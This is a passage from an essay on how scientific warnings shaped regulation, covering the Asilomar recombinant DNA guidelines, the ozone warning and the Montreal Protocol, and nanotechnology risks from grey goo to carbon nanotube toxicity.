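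The issue of human genetic engineering returned on its own. According to Berg, by 2015 the NIH committee mainly oversaw gene therapy, which attempts to treat patients by inserting genes.

The drug company Eli Lilly sent someone to Asilomar, but commerce wasn't on the agenda. Stanford had applied to patent the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the call for the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control the technology's safety, but Yi finds little evidence that it did.

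### Who kept control

The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, in his 1982 history *Genetic Alchemy*, objected that Asilomar considered only the experiments its participants wanted to do, not commercial or other uses. Most of those participants stood to gain from the research, and few worked in public health. He thought the organisers kept the circle small because they feared losing control of the issue. The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues more broadly in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that self-regulation protected scientists' independence in the short run and produced "reactive distrust" later.

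The organisers were fairly open about this motive. Berg warned the meeting that if its recommendations looked self-serving, scientists would "run the risk of having standards imposed", according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*.

The scientists turned the response to their warning only partly to their own advantage. The rules delayed their own experiments, by a couple of years in Watson's case. Excluding other experts also seems to have made the rules stricter. Fredrickson regretted the absence of infection specialists because they would have known how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ.

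Berg's defence is that scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work, and that flexible rules could be relaxed as the evidence came in. The second claim holds up well, but the first is doubtful because the lawsuits, the public hearings and twelve bills in Congress all came after Asilomar. None of the bills became law. Fredrickson thought lobbying by scientists had made legislators less eager to act, while Berg credited the prospect of a biotechnology industry.

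Outside pressure did loosen the scientists' control. When the guidelines changed at the end of 1978, the government added 14 members to the NIH committee, six of whom were not biologists. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the biologists' self-policing as a small part of a much larger process in which cities also mattered.

### Binding law in Cambridge, Massachusetts

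On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) should do recombinant DNA research in his city at all. The council stopped the more hazardous work for three months, then extended the ban to six, and created a review board of mostly non-scientists.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that it unanimously found the research safe to do under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council voted 9 to 0 for the resulting law in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977):

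- made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work
- banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment
- required laboratories to monitor whether bacteria were surviving in their workers' bodies
- set a fine of $200 a day, and let the city close the laboratory

It also adopted future NIH amendments automatically, but if the NIH lowered the containment for an experiment below its 1976 level, a city committee had to approve that experiment first.

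Because the feared hazards did not exist anywhere, comparing Cambridge with other cities can't show whether binding law made people safer, but it can show something about the law's drawbacks. Maxine Singer, who had co-chaired the Gordon Conference and helped to organise Asilomar, opposed legislation because she thought it would be inflexible. Cambridge legislated and still became one of the world's centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies in any case, but the law evidently didn't drive companies away. When firms wanted to manufacture with recombinant DNA, the council simply called the committee back to study the question (McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

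After a hundred hours of work, the board, a panel of ordinary residents, mostly agreed with the scientists, so involving the public was less dangerous than many scientists had feared. But this agreement also meant that the residents changed whom the rules covered far more than what they required.

### The 2025 anniversary

Scientists have reused the Asilomar format several times, including for a 2010 meeting on climate intervention. In February 2025, about fifty years after the original meeting, a summit called the Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology took place at the same conference centre. This time the organisers put weapons on the agenda, along with AI and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

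The summit produced 27 written appeals, called "entreaties", rather than a joint statement. Participants spent three months drafting them, and each needed the support of at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). One condemns biological weapons, and another proposes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

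Voluntary restraint is much harder now than in 1974, when Berg's group needed to persuade only a few laboratories, most of them dependent on the same funder. Evo 2 is an AI model trained on genetic sequences, and its developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added them back and posted the new version online.

A 10% threshold allows many views to be included without committing anyone to act on them. The 1975 statement was narrower and less democratic, but within 16 months it had become a condition of funding.

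### How far the warning got

Pollack's warning led to more action than most. Within about five years of his call to Berg, it had led to meetings, then a rule, and then fairly good compliance. It could do little to reduce harm because there was almost no harm to reduce. As a warning about accidental epidemics, it was a false alarm, though a reasonable one given what people knew, and the rules were a fairly small burden because they were easy to relax.

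The moratorium probably changed only procedures. Without it, recombinant DNA would probably look much the same today, perhaps a year or two further on. The clearest benefit was unintended. In the early 1970s, biochemists who had never handled germs were sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth and pouring gallons of live culture down the drain, and the guidelines forced them to learn better habits. Berg and Church both count this among the main results, and Church points out that natural germs were always more dangerous than the recombinant ones.

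## Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer: a warning that led to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that chemists developed around 1930 to replace refrigerants that could burn, corrode machinery or poison people. They worked so well that manufacturers also used them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluid for electronics. By 1968 annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so by the usual tests they were among the safest chemicals on the market.

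The warning about CFCs differed from the one about recombinant DNA in that the industry was already more than forty years old and the danger was real.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Molina (1996), in *Role of chlorine in stratospheric chemistry*, describes how CFCs attack it:

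1. CFCs escape from cans, refrigerators and foam. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down and rain doesn't wash them out, so they slowly drift up to the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom, and the two oxygen atoms pair up and leave (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

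The chlorine atom is unchanged after it destroys an ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy roughly 100,000 of them before another reaction binds it in a less reactive molecule.

Ozone destruction is much faster over Antarctica, because of a process nobody knew about in 1974. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office for the ozone treaties, explains that a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles free chlorine from compounds that normally hold it, and the ozone disappears when sunlight returns in spring.

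### The 1974 prediction

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, calculated in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that CFCs could stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time, destroying ozone as they broke down.

The warning rested on two findings, because no one had yet measured any loss of ozone. The amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched everything the industry had ever made, so nothing near the ground was removing them. Laboratory chemistry showed that ultraviolet light higher up would break them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Other scientists could check each finding separately instead of only arguing about the conclusion.

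The chemicals' long lifetimes also made it risky to wait for proof. If the prediction was right, the chlorine already rising through the atmosphere would keep destroying ozone for decades after factories stopped making the chemicals.

### The spray-can ban and the stall

Many Americans quickly stopped buying aerosols, and S. C. Johnson, a large maker of household products, dropped CFC propellants in 1975. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. The ban was easy to follow because pumps and roll-ons worked well and the replacement gases were cheaper. Some manufacturers had already switched, so the ban accounts for only part of the drop in American use.

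Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted aerosols. The big European producers did much less. The European Community asked for a 30% cut in aerosol use and capped factory capacity well above actual output. Europeans could read the same papers as Americans, so good science was evidently not enough to produce a strict rule. Unlike most of their European counterparts, American consumers and campaigners had taken up the issue.

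Then progress stopped. The use of CFCs in foam, car air conditioning and circuit board cleaning kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back to around its 1974 level. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested limiting all CFC production, but the Reagan administration did not pursue it. At about the same time DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes.

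The science also seemed to be getting less alarming. As chemists revised the speeds of dozens of reactions, the National Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16.5% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. An official reading the 1984 figure could reasonably have thought the warning was turning into a false alarm. Anyone judging its effect that year would have concluded that it had changed one product in a few countries.

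### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 about twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and to keep talking, but did not limit CFCs.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had forecast this. The 1974 warning had identified the right chemicals, but it described a gradual, worldwide thinning, mostly at much higher altitudes.

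Scientists did not yet agree on the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and some blamed winds or the solar cycle. The chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that delegates deliberately left the hole out of the talks for that reason. They signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. About two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments into the hole announced that ozone was low exactly where chlorine monoxide was high.

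The first version of the treaty was too weak to stop chlorine from rising, and governments tightened it repeatedly:

| Meeting | What rich countries agreed |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFC production and use by 1999 |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000, and pay into a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996, and limit HCFCs, the first substitutes, which damage ozone less |
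| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs, later substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate |

Poorer countries had extra time, until 2010, to phase out CFCs. The treaty lets its members speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers without another round of ratification. The first NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA had no such procedure. The fund still operates. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records a contribution round of almost $1 billion in 2023, and in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of which was money left over.

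### What has happened to the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported after the November 2026 meeting. The concentration of these substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

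Every four years WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment. The 2022 edition expected ozone to return to its 1980 level:

- by about 2040 over most of the world
- by about 2045 over the Arctic
- by about 2066 over the Antarctic

The full 2026 edition of the assessment comes out at the end of the year, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. When NOAA reported on the latest ozone hole in November, it still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century.

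The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and quotes an estimate by Paul Newman of the University of Maryland that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

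The treaty's drafters chose not to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and expected this use to shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that this use had grown by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They put the leak rate at about 3.6%, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports, and estimated that these leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The leaks are about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed level and only 0.5% had leaked.

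### The world without the treaty

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) models a world in which nobody controlled these chemicals and chlorine grew by 3% a year. In the model, two-thirds of the ozone layer is gone by 2065, according to a conference talk by Newman reported in Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. The radiation that causes sunburn more than doubles in the northern summer by 2060.

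In Newman and colleagues' model, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing within five years, once the air is cold enough for the kind of chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica. Measurements from the tropics alone would have looked reassuring for decades.

Other researchers have turned such losses into effects on people and the climate:

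- **Skin cancer.** An EPA model covers Americans born between 1890 and 2100. In it the treaty prevents 443 million skin cancers, 11 million of them melanomas, and 2.3 million deaths, according to the 2020 update of *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, by a UN panel. That is about 11,000 deaths for each year of births.
- **Warming.** Extra ultraviolet light would have stunted plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon dioxide. The panel's 2021 update of *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion* cites an estimate that this alone would have added 0.5–1.0 °C by 2100, with large uncertainties. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases themselves.

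These figures are very large partly because they come from models in which nobody ever acts. Chlorine that grows by 3% a year increases tenfold in the 78 years from 1987 to 2065. Governments would surely have acted well before then, if only because people would have been getting sunburned within minutes.

Estimates over shorter periods are more trustworthy because they depend less on the growth assumption. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, from 2015, found that the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 without the protocol. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* estimates that the protocol prevented a rise of up to 20% in the UV Index, a measure of sunburn risk, between 1996 and 2020 at the latitudes where most people live.

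A more realistic alternative is a treaty that came ten years later. At 3% growth, the stratosphere would have held about a third more chlorine when the cuts began, and much of it would have stayed there for most of a lifetime. That would have been a serious harm, but far less than losing two-thirds of the ozone layer.

### The CFC-11 episode

Manufacturers used CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, largely to make insulating foam. Legal production for that purpose ended everywhere in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling more slowly than expected since 2012, so someone was probably still making it.

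According to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, part of the extra gas came from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, and was probably newly produced. Chinese foam makers admitted to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

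*Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the extra emissions had hardly affected ozone up to that point. But foam releases its gas slowly, so if the CFC-11 had gone into foam, the factories would have made about six times the amount in the extra emissions. In that case, the hole's recovery would be delayed by about two years, even if production stopped over the following decade.

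This is good evidence of compliance because it comes from measuring the air. But scientists took six years to notice the cheating, and could trace it to China only because stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world have no such stations. At the November 2026 meeting, members failed to agree on new stations or on measures against illegal trade. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions don't match what countries report, but only encouraged governments to share data voluntarily.

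### Why this treaty worked

Richard Stolarski, who worked out the chlorine reaction in the early 1970s and later contributed to the 2009 model, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it did. There are several explanations for its success, but anything that was already true in 1982, during the stall, can't by itself explain why governments acted in 1987.

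A few companies in a handful of rich countries made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. This made the rules easy to negotiate and enforce. But there were just as few companies in 1982, so their small number doesn't by itself explain the timing of the treaty.

CFCs were phased out of spray cans first because replacements were available from the start. DuPont and others had identified candidates for refrigerators and foam in the 1970s, but these cost more and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if they would sell at a high enough price. The rule therefore did at least as much to create a market for substitutes as their availability did to make the rule possible.

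British and French officials suspected that the Americans wanted to ban a cheap product so that DuPont could sell an expensive one. DuPont did gain from the switch, and it preferred a treaty to a US law that would bind only American firms. CFCs were only about 2% of its revenue. But DuPont doesn't seem to have planned this. It had abandoned its research into substitutes around 1980, and in early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify a halt to production. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial interest probably explains why it didn't fight the treaty harder and why it moved fast afterwards, but not why the treaty exists.

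The EPA put the protocol's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained over $1 trillion. Acting on an environmental problem rarely benefits a country this much relative to the cost, and similar calculations helped win over a sceptical administration in 1987.

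The treaty bans trade in CFCs with countries that have not joined, so countries that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. This helps to explain why every country eventually signed up. It can't explain the original agreement, because the penalties were no threat until the big producers had joined.

The shock of the ozone hole is the most obvious thing that changed between 1982 and 1987. Whatever the delegates said about its influence, newspapers were printing maps of the hole while they negotiated. But the cuts they agreed to were far smaller than they would have chosen if they had taken the hole as proof that CFCs were destroying ozone. The hole's influence is much clearer in 1990, when governments knew its cause and agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

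The cost-benefit case and the ozone hole seem to have done the most to end the stall, and the industry's small size and the trade rules made the result last.

### What the warning added

The British scientists would have found the hole without Molina and Rowland, because they had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s for other reasons. But without the earlier work on chlorine, they would have had no explanation for it. Even with chlorine already suspected, researchers needed more than two years to confirm the cause. They used an instrument for detecting chlorine monoxide that James Anderson of Harvard had developed in the 1970s to test the 1974 theory. Without the theory or the instrument, they might have spent most of a decade investigating winds and sunspots.

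The warning also meant that diplomats already had a convention they could attach a protocol to, and chemical companies had a list of possible substitutes. The American cost-benefit figures depended entirely on the warning, because they were based on forecasts of global ozone loss and not on the Antarctic ozone hole.

The warning was more essential than Molina and Rowland were. At almost the same time, Stolarski and his colleague Ralph Cicerone described how chlorine destroys ozone, though they were thinking about sources such as rocket exhaust and volcanoes. Others had measured CFCs in the air. Someone would probably have connected these findings within a few years, and that delay might not have mattered much, given how little happened between 1978 and 1985.

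The warning made it through all six steps from attention to reduced harm. It clearly changed the technology and reduced the damage, but did not prevent it entirely. Thirteen years passed between the paper and the protocol. A hole in the ozone layer has opened over Antarctica every spring since around 1980 and, according to the 2022 forecast, will continue to do so until the 2060s.

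## Nanotechnology: large programmes of foresight and late rules

Molina and Rowland warned about two gases, but nanotechnology is a much vaguer subject. The word covers almost any engineering of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and its products include sunscreens, computer chips and tennis rackets.

Nanotechnology has prompted two main warnings. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that machines too small to see might one day copy themselves out of control. Toxicologists later warned that tiny particles and fibres could harm the lungs as asbestos does. Newspapers and politicians often treated the two warnings as one, although only the particles and fibres existed.

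### Machines that copy themselves

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* describes "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects atom by atom. Assemblers could also copy themselves. Drexler calculated that if each copy took 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become about 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of materials long before. He worried about a version that could feed on living matter, because it would not run out until it had done enormous damage. People call this scenario "grey goo".

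The idea reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics as technologies that could reproduce themselves, and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research. The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative the same year and mainly funded work in chemistry, materials and electronics.

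Many chemists thought assemblers were impossible. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that a mechanical hand could not place single atoms because its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins by bringing molecules together in a set order. Cells show that some molecular machines can work, but not that fast, dry, general-purpose ones can. Smalley was not a neutral judge, since he had lobbied for federal nanotechnology money and co-founded a company that sold carbon nanotubes.

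In 2000 Robert Freitas, a researcher sympathetic to Drexler, tried to put the fear of runaway self-copying machines into terms people could check. The machines would give off heat as they worked, so a fast outbreak would be easy to notice. He calculated that an outbreak slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take about 20 months to consume the living world, which might leave time to respond.

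Congress took the warning seriously enough to order a study in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law in December 2003. The study was to cover self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. The National Research Council's 2006 report concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such machines would perform, and it recommended experiments.

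By then Drexler had changed his emphasis. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories would have no use for free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so grey goo could hardly come about by accident and someone would have to design it deliberately.

### Why nanotubes resemble asbestos

*Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, traces the second warning to 1990, when researchers found that titanium dioxide particles about 30 nanometres across inflamed rats' lungs far more than particles of 250 nanometres. Two years later the same group reported that the particles' total surface area predicted the damage better than their weight. Smaller particles have more surface for the same weight, so a safety limit set by weight can miss the danger.

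Carbon nanotubes raised a more specific worry. They are rolled-up sheets of carbon, many of them a hundred or more times longer than they are wide. They are lighter and much stronger than steel, and they conduct electricity well. Scientists first described them in 1991, and by 1998 an article in *Science* had compared them with asbestos.

The comparison between nanotubes and asbestos depends on shape. Asbestos fibres are thin enough to reach the deepest parts of the lung. Cells called macrophages normally swallow dust and carry it away, but they can't swallow a fibre much longer than themselves. If the fibre also doesn't dissolve, it stays and keeps the tissue inflamed. Some fibres reach the mesothelium, the thin lining around the lungs, where they can cause a cancer called mesothelioma decades later. If nanotubes behave the same way, long straight ones should be dangerous, and short or tangled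 ones much less so.

Craig Poland and colleagues tested this prediction in 2008 by injecting mice with 50 micrograms of material in the abdomen, which has the same kind of lining as the chest and is easier to reach. They compared four kinds of nanotube, some long and some short or tangled, with long and short asbestos, and examined the lining after 24 hours and after seven days.

The long nanotubes, like long asbestos, caused inflammation and granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells around something the body cannot remove. The short nanotubes caused no significant inflammation or granulomas. Substances that washed off the nanotubes in water did not cause significant inflammation, so metal impurities were probably not to blame. But this was a week-long pilot study, and it could not show whether the inflammation would lead to cancer, as *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* points out.

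### Injection experiments

Other groups did look for cancer. The table gives some of their results, taken from a 2025 review by Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues. The review covers the carcinogenic potential of thick rigid and thin flexible multi-walled nanotubes (tubes made of several layers). In every case, the researchers injected the material into the abdomen.

| Year | Animals | Material and dose | Animals with mesothelioma |
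|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Mice bred to be prone to tumours | 3 mg of long nanotubes | 14 of 16 |
| 2008 | The same | 3 mg of blue asbestos | 14 of 18 |
| 2012 | The same | 0.003 mg of long nanotubes | 5 of 20 |
| 2012 | The same | 0.3 mg of long nanotubes | 19 of 20 |
| 2009 | Rats | 20 mg of short, thin nanotubes | 0 of 50 |
| 2009 | Rats | 2 mg of blue asbestos | 9 of 26 |
| 2018 | Rats | 1 mg per kg of body weight, four straight types | 51 of 51 |
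| 2018 | Rats | The same dose, three tangled types | 2 of 41 |

Critics of the first experiment said the dose was absurdly high. A mouse weighs about 25 grams, so 3 milligrams is like injecting a person with eight grams. The 2012 repeat removed most of that objection, because a quarter of the mice still developed cancer at a thousandth of the dose. The difference between shapes is also hard to dismiss, and the 2018 researchers regarded both cancers in the tangled group as spontaneous.

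Ahmed and colleagues stress that injection studies identify whether something can cause cancer (a hazard), not how likely it is to do so (a risk). The risk to factory workers depends on whether enough airborne nanotubes would reach the same tissue to cause cancer.

### Two years of breathing nanotubes

The best evidence on whether inhaled carbon nanotubes cause lung cancer comes from Japan. In *Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats*, Kasai, Umeda and colleagues (2016) kept rats in chambers containing dust of MWNT-7, a long, straight type of nanotube, for six hours a day, five days a week, for 104 weeks. Each group had 50 males and 50 females.

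| Dust in the air (micrograms per cubic metre) | Males with lung cancer | Females with lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 8 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 8 |

None of the rats developed mesothelioma of the chest lining, but this is weak evidence of safety because rats seldom get mesothelioma from breathing asbestos either. In a 1986 experiment that Ahmed and colleagues describe, rats that inhaled long asbestos fibres developed lung tumours but only two cases of mesothelioma. In a later experiment, researchers put MWNT-7 directly into rats' windpipes once a week for 13 weeks and then observed the animals for 91 weeks. Lung tumours and mesotheliomas both increased with the dose, according to *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction*.

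The asbestos comparison may have misled people into thinking that only long, straight fibres were dangerous and that thin, tangled nanotubes were therefore safe. Ahmed and colleagues review two-year studies in which thin, flexible nanotubes also caused lung cancer in rats. In one of them, the tangled type caused cancer and the straight type did not have a similar effect. So the early warning seems to have been right about the risk to the lining of the lung but incomplete about the risk to the lung itself.

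The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the carbon nanotube MWNT-7 as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" in 2014. It said there was too little evidence to classify any other nanotube, and Ahmed and colleagues want the agency to reconsider.

### What has happened to workers

Studies of people who handle nanotubes are small. *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Carbon Nanofibres* (2021) reviews them and finds mild effects, mostly chemical signs of inflammation, scarring or stress in blood, breath or phlegm. One study compared nine workers with four office staff, and another eight with seven. The largest covered 108 workers at 12 US companies and found more respiratory allergy among those with higher exposure.

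Almost all of these studies measured workers only once. People who handle nanotubes might differ from office staff in other ways, and an inflammation marker isn't a disease. Repeated measurements are more informative and have been less alarming. Yong and McCunney (2024), in *Evaluation of biological markers for the risk assessment of carbon black*, cite a review of nanomaterial workers in which all 11 one-off studies found an effect but three of the four that followed people over time did not. However, a Taiwanese study followed 124 workers who handled various nanomaterials and 77 who did not, and after six months the handlers showed signs of lung damage, according to *Club Cells*. Squillacioti, Charreau and colleagues (2024), in *Worse pulmonary function in association with cumulative exposure to nanomaterials*, also link longer or heavier exposure to poorer breathing.

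Workers' exposure varies widely. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre, which employers are not required to follow. At the 12 American companies, the median exposure to the finest dust was about a tenth of that, but the average was at the limit, so some workers must have been well above it. Operators at another plant breathed 45 to 57 micrograms per cubic metre. That measurement includes coarser clumps that never reach the deep lung, but the level is still close to the range in which the Japanese rats developed cancer.

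Researchers have not linked any human cancer to nanotubes. This is weak evidence of safety, because mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure and factories have made nanotubes in quantity for only about 20 years.

### Foresight written into policy

The 2003 Act commissioned a study of self-copying machines. It also required the government's nanotechnology programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns while the research was under way, and to ask ordinary citizens for their views. Few technologies, if any, have had a clearer legal commitment to foresight.

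The largest social-science result was a pair of centres, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The National Science Foundation gave the Arizona centre about $6.2 million for its first five years, starting in 2005. Under David Guston, it tried to practise anticipatory governance, which means building a broad capacity to steer technologies early. Its staff wrote scenarios, tracked research and public opinion, and in 2008 helped run a national forum in which 74 citizens at six sites discussed the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. The citizens finished less sure of the benefits than they began, and no agency had to act on their recommendations.

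The centre's budget was roughly a thousandth of annual federal spending on nanotechnology, so expecting the centre to have redirected the whole field would be unfair.

Its most concrete experiment took place inside laboratories. Erik Fisher had spent about three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, regularly asking researchers what decision they were facing, what they were considering, what else they could do and what might result. From 2009 he extended the method to 20 laboratories in several countries, where ten doctoral students asked the questions. The scientists kept control of their research and reported changes such as a different choice of material, safer handling or disposal, and new ideas for experiments. Many said the questions had helped their work.

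These are real but small changes in practice, and few other foresight programmes can show any. Most of the evidence is case reports by the visitors who asked the questions, and a scientist who has talked with a friendly visitor for months may well credit the visitor with something she would have done anyway. A better test would have assigned visitors to some laboratories at random and compared accident rates, waste or choice of materials with those in laboratories without visitors. It is also unclear whether any of the changes reached a factory.

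Britain put its effort into a single report. In 2003 Prince Charles, the heir to the throne, raised concerns about nanotechnology, the press reported them as a fear of grey goo, and a campaign organisation called the ETC Group demanded a moratorium on new nanomaterials. The government then asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report of July 2004, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, saw no prospect of self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. It was much more concerned about loose particles and nanotubes, and recommended that Britain:

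- treat them as new chemicals, even if the same substance in larger pieces was already on the register
- have factories and laboratories handle them as hazardous, and keep them out of the environment as far as possible, until more was known
- have independent scientists check them before companies put them into products such as cosmetics, and list them on the label
- set up a research centre on their risks, at £5–6 million a year for ten years

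The ministers welcomed the report but did not fund the centre. In 2007 the government's scientific advisers found that it had been spending only about £600,000 a year on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. European law later largely matched the other recommendations, but the cosmetics label took nine years and the chemical rules sixteen.

### Nordmann's objection

In 2009 Alfred Nordmann repeated his complaint about speculative ethics, this time with the Dutch scholar Arie Rip. They thought ethicists studying nanotechnology devoted too much effort to futuristic devices and too little to the materials and sensors then leaving the laboratory.

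The philosopher Rebecca Roache had already answered the original complaint in 2008, arguing in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" that objecting to speculation is a mistake. Ethicists should spend their time where it does the most good, and some remote possibilities matter so much that they deserve attention now. Refusing to discuss a technology until it exists also gives up the chance to influence which technologies are developed. The complaint largely doesn't apply to Guston's scenarios anyway, because he did not predict any one future.

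Both sides have a point, but the history of nanotechnology doesn't fit Nordmann's idea of a fixed supply of concern very well. The risks of particles certainly received too little attention. The Government Accountability Office found that the US nanotechnology programme spent about $38 million, or 3% of its budget, on health, safety and environmental research in 2006, and that 22 of the 119 projects it counted were not really about risk. But agencies had spent the other 97% on making nanotechnology work, so ethicists had not taken the money from risk research.

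In Britain, the speculative fear of grey goo probably drew attention to a more realistic risk. It made headlines that helped to produce an inquiry, which spent most of its time on nanoparticles. Nordmann might answer that the ETC Group had been campaigning about particles anyway. His objection is stronger for the American citizens' forum, which discussed human enhancement in the same year that the first mouse studies linked nanotubes to mesothelioma.

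### Voluntary reporting

Regulators need to know who is making a material before they can control it, and nobody knew this about nanomaterials. Hansen and colleagues report one estimate of 900 tonnes of nanotubes produced worldwide in 2003 and another of 65 tonnes of nanotubes and fibres in 2006. An inventory of consumer products marketed as containing nanomaterials grew from 212 products in 2006 to 1,317 in 2011, but it relied on manufacturers' descriptions.

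Britain and the United States asked companies to report voluntarily. The British scheme ran for two years and received 13 submissions. The American one received submissions from 31 organisations before it ended in 2009. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1,100 nanotechnology companies in the United States. Even if only a quarter of them had anything to report, nearly nine in ten of that quarter did not take part.

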